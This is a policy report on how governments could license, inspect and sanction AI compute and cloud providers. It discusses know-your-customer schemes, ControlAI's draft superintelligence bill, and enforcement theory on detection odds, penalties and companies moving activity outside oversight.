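# Investigative and enforcement powers over AI compute and cloud providers

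## Compute providers, their overseers and the powers at issue

A compute provider is a company that operates data centres or rents out the computing power inside them. AI developers depend on these companies because a large model needs thousands of accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI), and those chips need land, cooling and as much electricity as a small town.

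Interest in regulating AI through these companies dates mostly from 2023 and 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the usual case for it, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises in four properties of computing power: officials can detect it, because large data centres are hard to hide; they can restrict access to it; they can measure it; and only a handful of firms make the chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was an early attempt to use these properties. Its two main requirements, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), were that owners of very large clusters report their locations and that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained the most compute-intensive models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but governments have kept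 working on the idea, in some places through licensing, as in the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

An oversight body is the public authority that licenses, designates or supervises compute providers, and a licensee is a company that holds a licence. Which powers the body should have, and over whom, depends a good deal on how the industry divides its work.

### Who supplies computing power, and what they can see

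The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, own many of their buildings and chips. Some, like Meta, run the chips mainly for their own use. Co-location landlords lease out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the machines. In AI, many of these landlords are former bitcoin miners, such as TeraWulf and Core Scientific, that already had a large grid connection. Their tenants are often specialist accelerator clouds such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Fluidstack. The commentator measuredai writes in *Neoclouds* that these firms sign leases of 10 to 15 years and fill the halls with chips that command premium prices for two to five years. Resellers, which can include hyperscalers, buy capacity from someone else and sell it on.

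The table below is partly inferred from who owns and runs what, and it also draws on Heim and colleagues' survey of provider records. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) reports that companies told Singapore's digital ministry that a data centre operator may neither own nor manage the servers in its building, and the table takes this into account.

| | Premises and power draw | Hardware | Customer identity | Workload |
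|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-location landlord | Both, usually tenant by tenant | The racks from outside, at most | Its tenant, rarely the tenant's customers | Almost nothing beyond hints in the power draw |
| Hyperscaler or accelerator cloud | Both in its own buildings; its own share in a rented one | Type, number and often how hard each chip is working | The direct customer | Likely type and size; normally no code or data |
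| Reseller that runs no machines | Neither | What its contract lists | The customer it sells to | What the customer declares |

Some of this information is much easier to fake than the rest. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify names, addresses and other account details. Billing records, which show which machines a customer used and for how many hours, are very hard for the customer to alter. Power draw and network traffic fall in between, since a customer can disguise a workload but will probably lose performance by doing so. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it, so it covers the information that customers can most easily forge.

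Billing records also allow a rough estimate of how much computation a customer could have done:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of accelerators, $P$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the share of that peak in actual use and $t$ the rental time. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching $10^{26}$ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order, takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That estimate looks high, because at the H100's peak of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second the product is closer to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$. The result is the most computation a single training run could have used with that provider, since the customer may have split the time among many small jobs. It also misses runs that a customer splits between providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the total.

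Providers find it harder to tell what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI workloads across ten model architectures with up to 95% accuracy, using technical readings from the machines and no customer code. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error leads to a false report to a regulator. A provider cannot determine finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at the customer's code or data, which its contracts normally forbid.

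All of this treats the provider as a check on someone else. When a hyperscaler trains its own models, it is both the provider and the developer, so the oversight body is back to relying on self-reports.

### One site, four companies

At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on the shore of Lake Ontario in New York State, different companies own the buildings, own the computing equipment and use it. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, describes the contracts. Project companies sponsored by TeraWulf own the buildings and rent them, once finished, to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, along with deployment and operating services. AI XPV Platform, a financing vehicle, borrows from investors to buy the racks of Google-designed accelerators and leases them to Anthropic for five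 years. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists Anthropic as the "likely" final user. The site had about 42 megawatts of computing equipment running in August 2026, and Epoch projects 378 megawatts by early 2027.

An inspector who wants to know what is running there would get different information from each company. TeraWulf can let the inspector in and show the power readings. AI XPV Platform holds title to the chips, but its files are probably leases and loan agreements. Fluidstack should know how the equipment is performing, and only Anthropic knows which model it is training. If a law puts the duty to provide information on "the operator" or "the owner", that duty falls on one of these companies, perhaps unintentionally.

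The companies involved can also change. Google can take over the building lease if Fluidstack stops paying, and Broadcom, which guarantees most of the chip debt, can take over the chip lease if Anthropic stops paying. TeraWulf has also leased another 60 megawatts at Lake Mariner to a different tenant, Core42.

Fluidstack resells space and services at Lake Mariner, since Anthropic leases the chips separately. At Sines in Portugal, computing power itself is resold. Start Campus builds and runs the site, and Nscale (2026) has announced it will install more than 66,000 Nvidia accelerators there for Microsoft from late 2027. ECO News' *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* reports that Microsoft will use them to serve its own customers. Neither Start Campus nor Nscale needs to know who those customers are.

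Some public records already allow for part of this. The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, a register connected with a tax exemption, has separate columns for owner, occupant and operator, but none for the owner of the chips or the final user.

### The powers, from mild to severe

An oversight body could hold any of the following powers. The order runs roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

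1. Licence conditions set the terms on which a company may operate, such as security standards or a duty to keep customer records.
2. Routine reports keep the oversight body informed of incidents, capacity and changes of ownership without its having to ask.
3. An information notice, a legally binding written demand for documents, data or explanations, gets an answer to a specific question.
4. An audit tests the company's records and systems against what the company has claimed.
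5. Inspection by consent lets officials see premises and equipment for themselves, with the company's agreement.
6. Interviews draw out what staff know and never wrote down.
7. Entry and search under warrant secures evidence that a company might otherwise withhold or destroy.
8. A direction, a binding order to do or stop doing something, corrects a problem while it is still going on.
9. Financial penalties take away the profit of a breach and deter the next one.
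10. Suspension or revocation of the licence removes a company that is no longer fit to carry on the activity.
11. Prosecution punishes deliberate or grave wrongdoing through the criminal courts.
12. Emergency shutdown stops the machines at once, where ordinary procedure would be too slow to prevent serious harm.

The order is debatable, since a direction to disconnect the largest customer may cost a company far more than a fine, and a compulsory interview can feel worse than a search. Shutdown goes last because it also affects every other customer on the same machines, including those with no part in the problem.

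A company may also be unable to carry out an order it receives. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can readily cut off a customer's account, and many already do. However, a provider currently cannot single out one model to stop without looking at the customer's code or data. A landlord has even less precise control, since it can do little more than cut a tenant's power or access.

### Four meanings of "beyond the licensed scope"

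Every regulator has a perimeter, the legal boundary around the firms and activities it is responsible for. A proposal that an oversight body should investigate "beyond the licensed scope" may mean any of four things.

(a) The first group is firms that should hold a licence but do not. An accelerator cloud may never have applied, or an operator may have divided its capacity among sister companies to stay below a size threshold. These firms can be hard to find. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, satellite images can leave it unclear who owns the chips at a site and who uses it. TechSpot reports Epoch's estimate that, as of November 2025, sites absent from all news coverage, rumours and databases accounted for roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Such sites may be licensed, but an oversight body that had only its own register could not tell which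 ones were not.

(b) A licensee may also do things that its licence does not cover. For example, a licence might cover backup power and incident plans, while the company also trains its own models or misstates its capacity to lenders. An oversight body that may inspect the company's generators may not necessarily ask about this other conduct.

(c) Third parties, such as customers, suppliers and landlords, may hold the evidence or may have taken part in the breach. US export control has recently moved towards covering third parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 the bureau issued a new rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export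 Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. This applies even if the supplier has no dealings with that company. The supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

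(d) Offences under other laws or in other sectors, such as smuggling, sanctions evasion, money laundering and fraud, can also involve a data centre. Customs officers, the police or a financial regulator usually handle them. The suspicions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, are of this kind. US officials have reportedly wanted to place the company on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

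One case can involve all four. Suppose a licensed landlord lets a data hall to an unlicensed accelerator cloud and lies to its bank about the tenant. The cloud fills the hall with smuggled chips and rents them to a foreign customer. The cloud falls under (a), the landlord's lie under (b), the customer under (c) and the smuggling under (d).

Licence conditions and the power to revoke a licence work only against those who hold one. For firms under (a) and third parties under (c), the oversight body therefore needs statutory powers over people the licence does not cover, chiefly information notices, search under warrant and prosecution. Under (b) and (d), it may already be dealing with a company that is obliged to answer, and the difficulty is whether it has the authority to ask the question or must pass what it finds to another agency.

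### Waiting for reports and looking for breaches

Passive regulation relies on applications, self-reports and complaints. In active investigation, the regulator chooses its own targets and gathers its own evidence. This distinction is separate from when the regulator acts. Ex ante supervision, which takes place before anything has gone wrong, can be entirely passive, as when a regulator only reviews every licensee's annual return. A regulator that acts only after signs of a breach, which is ex post supervision, may still investigate actively.

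Heim and colleagues make a related distinction at the level below, where providers oversee their customers. Under record keeping, a provider only has to retain data. Under verification, it has to check, through spot checks for less risky activity or continuous monitoring for riskier activity. They also complained in 2024 that neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed practical means of spot-checking or gathering evidence. A scheme can easily be active at one level and passive at the other, with cloud companies checking their customers diligently while the oversight body reads whatever the companies choose to send.

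Licensing on its own tends to make a regulator passive, mainly because the process starts with the company's application. The regulator's file consists largely of what the licensee says about itself in that application and in later reports, and the regulator has no file on the firms in (a). Staff time also tends to go to applications and renewals, because these have deadlines and applicants complain about delays, whereas nobody complains about an investigation that an official never opened. Revoking a licence is also an awkward sanction, since it may cut off banks or hospitals that run on the same servers.

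This argument rests on incentives, which a legislature can counteract. Licence conditions can require a company to keep detailed logs and admit inspectors without notice, which gives an active investigator a better start than it would have with a company it does not already oversee. Whether regulators use such access is an empirical question.

No oversight body has supervised AI compute providers for long enough to settle that question from its own record, so the evidence has to come from several other sources, all of them incomplete. Proposals describe what a regime could do but have no results to report. Enforcement theory predicts how firms should respond to the risk of detection and the size of the penalty, given assumptions about what firms know and want. Field experiments can isolate the effect of an inspection or an audit, but in industries that differ greatly from cloud computing.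 The histories of labour, financial and nuclear regulators cover real institutions over decades, but much besides the regulators' powers changed during that time. Statutes and court decisions establish what officials may do, but not whether it works. The enforcement cases over AI chips are closest to the subject, but they are few and include only detected breaches.

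## Proposals for overseeing compute providers

Researchers first proposed that compute providers monitor their customers, and gave less thought to who should oversee the providers. Heim and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme of this kind in 2024, while the Biden order was still in force. At the time, regulators relied heavily on AI developers' self-reports, and Heim and colleagues wanted a second source of information to check those reports against. The scheme gives the provider four jobs.

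### What a provider can do for the state

As a *securer*, the provider protects buildings, networks and equipment to prevent theft of customers' models. This requires no information about the customer's work. Heim and colleagues judged the usual measures sufficient against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They left it to regulators to set a higher standard for sites that can train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

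As a *record keeper*, a provider retains account details, billing records and figures on how customers use its machines. Officials could use these to follow national trends, link an account to a real company, or trace a model after an accident. The regulator would get high-level usage figures on request, but detailed records would stay with the provider unless an enforcement case or a court required them. Providers already keep most of these records, so the paper rates this job highly feasible.

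The *verifier* compares what a customer says with what the machines show. Heim and colleagues describe a procedure for this:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each one and stores the readings for power, network traffic and chip activity.
3. It uses those readings to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, for each type of job.
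4. It confirms the identity of any customer who wants such a set-up and takes a declaration of what the customer plans to run.
5. It compares the declaration with the readings from the actual job, and follows up where they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

A customer might declare, for example, that it is training several small models, when one large model would have to be reported to the government. If tens of thousands of chips then run at a steady rate and exchange little data with the outside world, the provider has reason to doubt the declaration, even without reading any code. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments can verify finer details, such as whether the customer ran a required safety test. These are sealed areas of a chip that let a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated them for this purpose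 in commercial use.

Finally, an *enforcer* refuses, slows or cuts off service. The proposed preventive version seems more useful. A customer gets no capacity above a set amount until it shows it has notified the government of its training run.

The state would still decide when a developer may have large amounts of computing power, hear appeals, and investigate the developer once a provider has flagged a problem. In the United States, this would probably require new legislation. Heim and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act let the government demand information from companies but gave it no ongoing means of verification, and that the emergency-powers law behind the foreign-customer rules did not cover Americans.

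The evidence for feasibility comes from privacy policies, published research and six interviews with commercial providers. It is decent evidence about the records a cooperative company holds, but it does not test how a regulator would work in practice. None of those companies was hiding a customer or contesting an order, and no official had to decide which data centre to visit.

One argument in the paper can be checked on its own terms. A customer could evade a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. If the run needs $C$ operations and the threshold is $T$, the number of providers $n$ must satisfy

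$$n > \frac{C}{T}$$

for every share to stay below the threshold. Heim and colleagues assume that a new generation of models needs about ten times the computation of the last, so with $T$ set just above existing models the customer needs more than ten large providers, and few exist. But a run only 50% over the threshold needs just two. The argument protects against big jumps in scale and does little about runs near the line, which is why providers would also have to exchange information about their customers.

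### Knowing the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is an earlier and more specific proposal for the identity check. It borrows the idea from banking, where the law requires institutions to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers, had already called for something similar.

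Egan and Heim's scheme starts at a threshold of total computation, initially the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers would track each customer's total through billing records and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing power than the threshold or far more.

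The checks cover company registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The customer also states its purpose, and the provider looks into any subletting. After that, the provider watches for use that exceeds or contradicts the stated purpose.

Providers would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, which most would not. A customer might match it by being on a US export-control list, having strong ties to a country of concern or being unable to explain its funding, for example. Nearly all the suggested factors concern who the customer is, but one is a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. An established American developer whose paperwork raised no concerns might trigger only that factor, each time it moved up to a new scale.

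The reports would go to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce, which could order a provider to stop serving a customer and penalise providers that failed to comply. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility of spot checks on companies seeking computing power, and of staff who look for violations themselves, perhaps by searching the dark web for undisclosed resale. They present this active investigation as something to consider if the threat grows, whereas the reporting duties are the core of the scheme.

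The proposal's own banking example suggests that enforcement should play a more central role. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the change the penalty caused, but the example does not seem to support waiting years to bring a first case.

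The government took up parts of the idea in the 2023 order, since revoked, and in a rule on identifying foreign customers that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses export licences instead. Heim and colleagues wanted customer checks to cover domestic developers too, but none of these measures does that. Campaigners have since included the KYC duty in plans for a regulator with much stronger powers.

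### A licence, then an inspector

The non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, broadly AI that surpasses human abilities and could escape human control. Its plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn Britain's AI Security Institute, which now studies and tests models, into an independent licensing authority. Developers would need one licence to train large models and another to build applications on them. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. A board could order a model to be shut down. An edition of the plan for other countries adds that developers who break its bans on dangerous capabilities could lose their licences, have their systems deleted and face prosecution.

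The compute licence would apply above $10^{17}$ operations per second, which about 100 H100 chips could reach. A data centre running constantly at that speed would need more than three years to complete the $10^{25}$ operations at which ControlAI's training licence begins. The 2023 US order's reporting threshold for computing clusters was a thousand times higher, at $10^{20}$ operations per second. A low threshold could help against split training runs, but ControlAI does not explain its figure, which would cover many small operators with no realistic part in frontier AI.

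The plan also gives the regulator severe sanctions but no investigative powers. The regulator could not demand documents or enter a building, so a provider that lied in its application would probably keep its licence until somebody else exposed the lie.

ControlAI later filled that gap with a draft law. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the group wrote the law with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. It is unlikely to become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely do. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) describes such bills as a common way of raising awareness. The draft is still worth reading closely because it turns general demands for oversight into specific powers.

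ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drops the compute licence and would instead have the Home Secretary designate providers, giving priority to those that supply a large share of the country's AI computing power. A designated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing power each one receives and, as far as it knows, the purpose. It would also have to report regularly on its capacity and its largest customers. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the law.

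The bill defines a provider as anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available AI computing capacity in the UK. At a British site arranged like Lake Mariner, the definition would probably cover both the financing vehicle that leases out the chips and the firm that services them. A landlord supplying only space and electricity might fall outside it.

The draft bill provides for "challenge inspections" of any premises except homes, and it does not require a warrant. Inspectors could examine systems and data, demand explanations, and test an AI model while preventing the company's staff from watching. They could inspect a designated provider without any suspicion, as well as any AI developer with monitoring obligations under the bill's rules on dangerous capabilities. For anyone else, the Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to suspect them of developing superintelligence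 or automating AI research, both of which the bill bans.

The inspection triggers have an odd gap. An undesignated reseller that ignored its duty to report suspicions would face a civil penalty, but that failure alone does not appear among the grounds for inspecting it. The Home Secretary would first have to designate the reseller or find grounds to suspect one of the more serious offences.

Individuals could face life imprisonment for developing superintelligence, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Someone who obstructed an inspector or gave false information to conceal something could go to prison for two years. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity. An order based on a suspected or likely breach would last as long as the notice specified, with no upper limit. An emergency direction, which would not require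 a breach, would expire after six months unless the Home Secretary renewed it and explained why to Parliament. It seems strange that only the emergency power has a time limit. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate attempt to amend a cybersecurity bill to include powers to shut down data centres.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would need approval from a new federal department before deploying advanced systems, and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the department would monitor those systems throughout their life cycle. The sanctions include up to 20 years in prison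 and the forced dissolution of a company. These powers apply to developers, so they would affect a compute provider mainly if it is also a developer.

### When the provider is also the developer

Under the schemes described at the start of this section, the provider investigates its customers. Even an independent provider has a reason to be lenient, since it may lose a large contract if it reports a customer to the government. The incentive is much stronger when the provider also builds the model or has a large financial stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues warn that both parties then gain from false reports. They also insist that a company should not escape the rules by describing its own training runs as internal use.

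They suggest whistleblower schemes, random checks and, for companies with their own data centres, direct inspection by the regulator. For the longer term, they suggest prudential regulation, the kind of supervision used to keep banks sound. Providers would have to be independent enough of developers for the providers' checks to be meaningful, and a company that failed to meet this requirement could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. They compare the problem to that of corporations that run their own banks. The comparison is promising but brief, and it leaves open how often examiners would visit and what they would be entitled to see.

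A registry of advanced chips would help officials find firms that do not declare their clusters. Companies would report each sale or transfer, so that officials could compare the chips a company had bought with the clusters it had declared. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes an international version. Chips would disappear from the registry once they were smuggled, but the missing entries could at least give investigators a place to start.

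Governments that want to check on one another face a harder version of the same conflict. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. It lists things to verify, including the properties of a training run, safety test results, and the size and speed of computing resources. A provider can measure computing resources quite well from outside, but a foreign government may have little reason to believe the provider, which operates under the laws of the country being checked. Heim and colleagues cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Foreign inspectors would therefore need their own measurements. ControlAI's bill would oblige British ministers to seek a treaty with inspection arrangements, but it does not specify who would inspect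 or what would justify a visit.

The table sets the four fullest proposals side by side, using the four meanings of "beyond the licensed scope" from the previous section.

| | Four provider roles (2024) | KYC scheme (2023) | ControlAI's licensing plan | ControlAI's UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigative power** | Provider's checks on customers; state spot checks on providers | Provider's checks on customers; optional state spot checks | None specified | Returns, demands for records, entry, tests of AI systems |
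| **Trigger** | Suspicious use or an unreported run; none for spot checks | Customer reaches the threshold or fits a risk profile | None specified | None for designated providers and AI developers with monitoring obligations; reasonable suspicion for others |
| **Sanction** | Customer loses service; provider might lose a licence | Order to stop service; penalties for providers | Loss of licence, shutdown, deletion, prosecution | Penalties, suspension, fines, prison |
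| **(a) Firms outside the scheme** | A chip registry might expose them | Possible search for undisclosed resale | Need a licence, but no means of finding them | Must report suspicions; entry on suspicion of a grave offence |
| **(b) A provider's other conduct** | Its ties to AI developers | Not covered | Its own AI development | Only conduct connected with superintelligence |
| **(c) Third parties** | Customers | Customers, their owners and subtenants | Customers, through KYC | AI developers with monitoring obligations; anyone else under reasonable suspicion |
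| **(d) Offences under other laws** | Provider answers existing warrants and sanctions law | Links to export-control enforcement | Not covered | Information may not be used for them |

### Confidentiality, surveillance, cost and relocation

Customers put valuable code and data on rented machines because they trust the provider not to look. Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies even sell services designed to make looking technically impossible. The usual reply, that billing records and machine readings are enough, is fair for the two schemes that rely on providers, as long as the question is how much computing power a customer used and roughly what for. It does not resolve the concern for ControlAI's bill, which lets inspectors examine the data itself. The bill requires inspectors to protect legally privileged material and national security, but that passage does not mention trade secrets.

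People who worry about surveillance are more concerned about the government than the provider. Experience supports this concern. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to gain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They propose limiting the risk by applying the rules only to the few companies working at the largest scale and having providers report only when they reasonably suspect a violation. Reports about customers in allied countries could go to those customers' own governments.

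ControlAI's bill has a stricter safeguard, which lets officials use the information they collect only for the bill's own purposes. This would reassure customers, but it would hinder the enforcement of other laws. An inspector who came across smuggled chips or a fraudulent loan could not use the information to help customs or the police. A legislature that wants its oversight body to deal with (d) has to loosen that restriction, perhaps by naming the agencies and offences for which sharing is allowed.

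The figures on cost come from banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget for FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules, was $229 million. On those numbers, the industry spends nearly 180 times as much as its supervisor, which keeps the government's costs low but puts most of the burden on the industry. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a handful of customers and a few rich providers. That was reasonable at the threshold they chose but would not be at 100 chips. Even at their own threshold, they expected more customers to cross it as training runs grew. High compliance costs could also drive out small providers and strengthen the largest, so a company like Microsoft may stand to gain when it asks for the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that public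 agencies supply common standards and open-source tools to keep costs down for smaller firms.

The last worry is that business will move to countries with weaker rules. This is more plausible here than in many industries because cloud customers can rent machines abroad without moving any staff. Both papers propose international agreement as the response. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* supports them to some extent. It compares nine areas of AI policy, using the risk of companies shopping for lenient rules as one criterion, and finds strong benefits from internationalising the oversight of compute providers. Getting governments to agree is harder than identifying these benefits, however. Heim and colleagues recall how Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes, and some countries may see lax oversight of AI as a similar way to attract companies.

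Their fallback is to sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules. That depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips, and it could damage the American chip industry that helps sustain that lead. Nobody has measured how much business is at stake. Egan and Heim could only estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and Heim and colleagues called for research on how readily companies would move.

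## What enforcement theory predicts

The proposals list powers and sanctions, but they seldom address how likely a breach is to be detected or whether the penalty would outweigh the profit. Economists and criminologists have studied both questions for decades, mostly in relation to pollution, tax evasion and burglary.

### When a breach pays

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. Let $g$ be a company's gain from a breach, $p$ the chance that a regulator detects and proves it, and $F$ the penalty. In Becker's version offenders keep the gain even when they pay the penalty, so a breach is worth $g - pF$ on average. A company that cares only about the average therefore complies when

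$$pF > g$$

Suppose a compute provider could earn $10 million by secretly renting accelerators to a customer it is supposed to refuse. A $20 million fine would deter the provider only if the chance of detection exceeded one half. If the fine were capped at $1 million, even certain detection would not deter the provider, because it would still make a profit of $9 million.

Low caps on fines are common. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, mention that many US states limit fines for environmental violations, for example to $5,000 a day. At that rate, a regulator would have to prove 2,000 days of violation to cancel a $10 million gain. Singapore's data centre law also caps penalties. A small reseller cannot pay more than it owns, whatever fine the law allows.

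Confiscating the gain helps, but only to a limited extent. The condition for deterrence becomes $p(F + g) > g$, so the $20 million fine deters if the chance of detection is above one third, while the $1 million fine still requires a chance of about 91%. Under a low cap, deterrence therefore depends mainly on suspending the licence. If a suspension would cost the provider $40 million, the fine and suspension together total $41 million, and a detection chance of about 24% is enough.

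In Becker's model, raising a fine costs the government very little, whereas raising the chance of detection takes staff. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to check almost nobody and impose enormous fines on the few who are caught. An oversight body with capped fines can hardly do this. Becker adds that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, including burglary and car theft, that fit this pattern. Those studies are a poor guide to how a large cloud company would behave, but a reseller with little to lose might take similar risks.

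A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so Becker puts its net cost to society near zero, apart from the cost of collecting it. Imprisoning an offender or suspending a data centre's licence also burdens other people, which is a reason to raise the cap on fines before relying on suspension.

### What a random check can find

The chance of detection depends on what inspectors check. Suppose a provider declares which accelerators it has and who uses each one, and an inspector compares a random selection with the declaration. If a share $f$ of the accelerators is misdeclared and the inspector checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

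$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 2% of the 10,000 accelerators in a data centre are misdeclared, an inspector who checks 150 at random (1.5% of the total) has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95%, of finding at least one of them. The size of the site barely matters if the misdeclared share stays the same, so 150 checks would do about as well among 100,000 accelerators. But if only 200 of those 100,000 were misdeclared, or 0.2%, the inspector would need about 1,500 checks for the same chance.

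The formula treats each pick as independent, which slightly understates the chance of detection when the inspector never checks the same chip twice. Its other assumptions can overstate that chance. It assumes that the inspector chooses from every accelerator on the site, but a list supplied by the provider may leave some out. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry. If half of them pass unnoticed, the chance falls from 95% to 78%. Finally, it assumes that the picks are scattered across the site. If the inspector saves time by checking two full racks of 75 chips, and the misdeclared chips also fill whole racks, the chance is only about 4%.

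Companies can also prepare for visits. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, describes "sanitised areas", parts of a plant that a company sets up to show inspectors and does not need for its operations. In a data centre, this might be a hall with perfect records next to one that the inspector never sees.

A false entry also does not prove a breach, as it may be a clerical error. If only half of discoveries lead to a penalty, the 95% chance of discovery becomes about a 48% chance of a penalty, and the $20 million fine no longer deters a $10 million gain. The calculation therefore implies that inspectors need several powers together, namely unannounced entry to the whole site, access to usage records that connect each chip to a customer, and interviews or information notices to establish why an entry was wrong.

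### When the chips are somewhere else

All of this assumes that the chips are at a site the oversight body may enter. If there is a 70% chance that they are at a licensed site, the overall chance of finding one is $0.70 \times 0.95$, or about 67%. Checking every accelerator at every licensed site would raise that to only 70%.

The 67% describes the regulator's position. Violators know where their own chips are, so they face a 95% chance at a licensed site and none outside the perimeter. Suppose that moving outside costs $m$ and that the chance of detection there is $q$. A breach is then unprofitable only if

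$$g < \min(pF,\; m + qF)$$

With the $20 million fine, a breach at a licensed site carries an expected penalty of $19 million, more than the $10 million gain. But if an unlicensed warehouse costs an extra $3 million and nobody looks there, the violator can move there and keep $7 million. Raising the fine to $200 million would not deter the move, because the chance of paying it is zero. With the original fine, a 40% chance of detection at the warehouse would add an expected $8 million to the $3 million cost of moving, making the breach unprofitable.

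As more violators move, the share of hidden chips at licensed sites drops below 70%, and the overall chance of detection falls towards zero. The oversight body might not notice, because its inspectors would find fewer breaches each year and could take that as success.

How much activity would be displaced depends mainly on how hard it is to move. A few hundred smuggled accelerators are much easier to hide than a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, so displacement seems a more serious worry with small operators and resellers.

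### Climbing from persuasion to suspension

A threat of suspension works only if the company believes it. If the provider in the earlier example thinks the regulator would suspend its licence in one case out of five, its expected loss from the $40 million suspension is $8 million. Adding the $1 million fine brings the expected penalty to $9 million, which is less than the gain even if detection is certain. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite, explains why companies may doubt such threats. Some agencies have no effective power except withdrawing a licence, which is politically impossible in all but extraordinary cases. His example is taking a television station off the air. Cutting off a large cloud company would be at least as hard.

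Braithwaite's answer, which he developed further with Ian Ayres, is the enforcement pyramid. A regulator begins with persuasion and moves up a step only if the company still fails to comply:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. criminal prosecution
5. suspension of the licence or closure of the plant
6. permanent revocation

The steps can vary by industry. Most cases should end at one of the lowest steps, because companies can see what comes next and the regulator relents when a company starts to cooperate.

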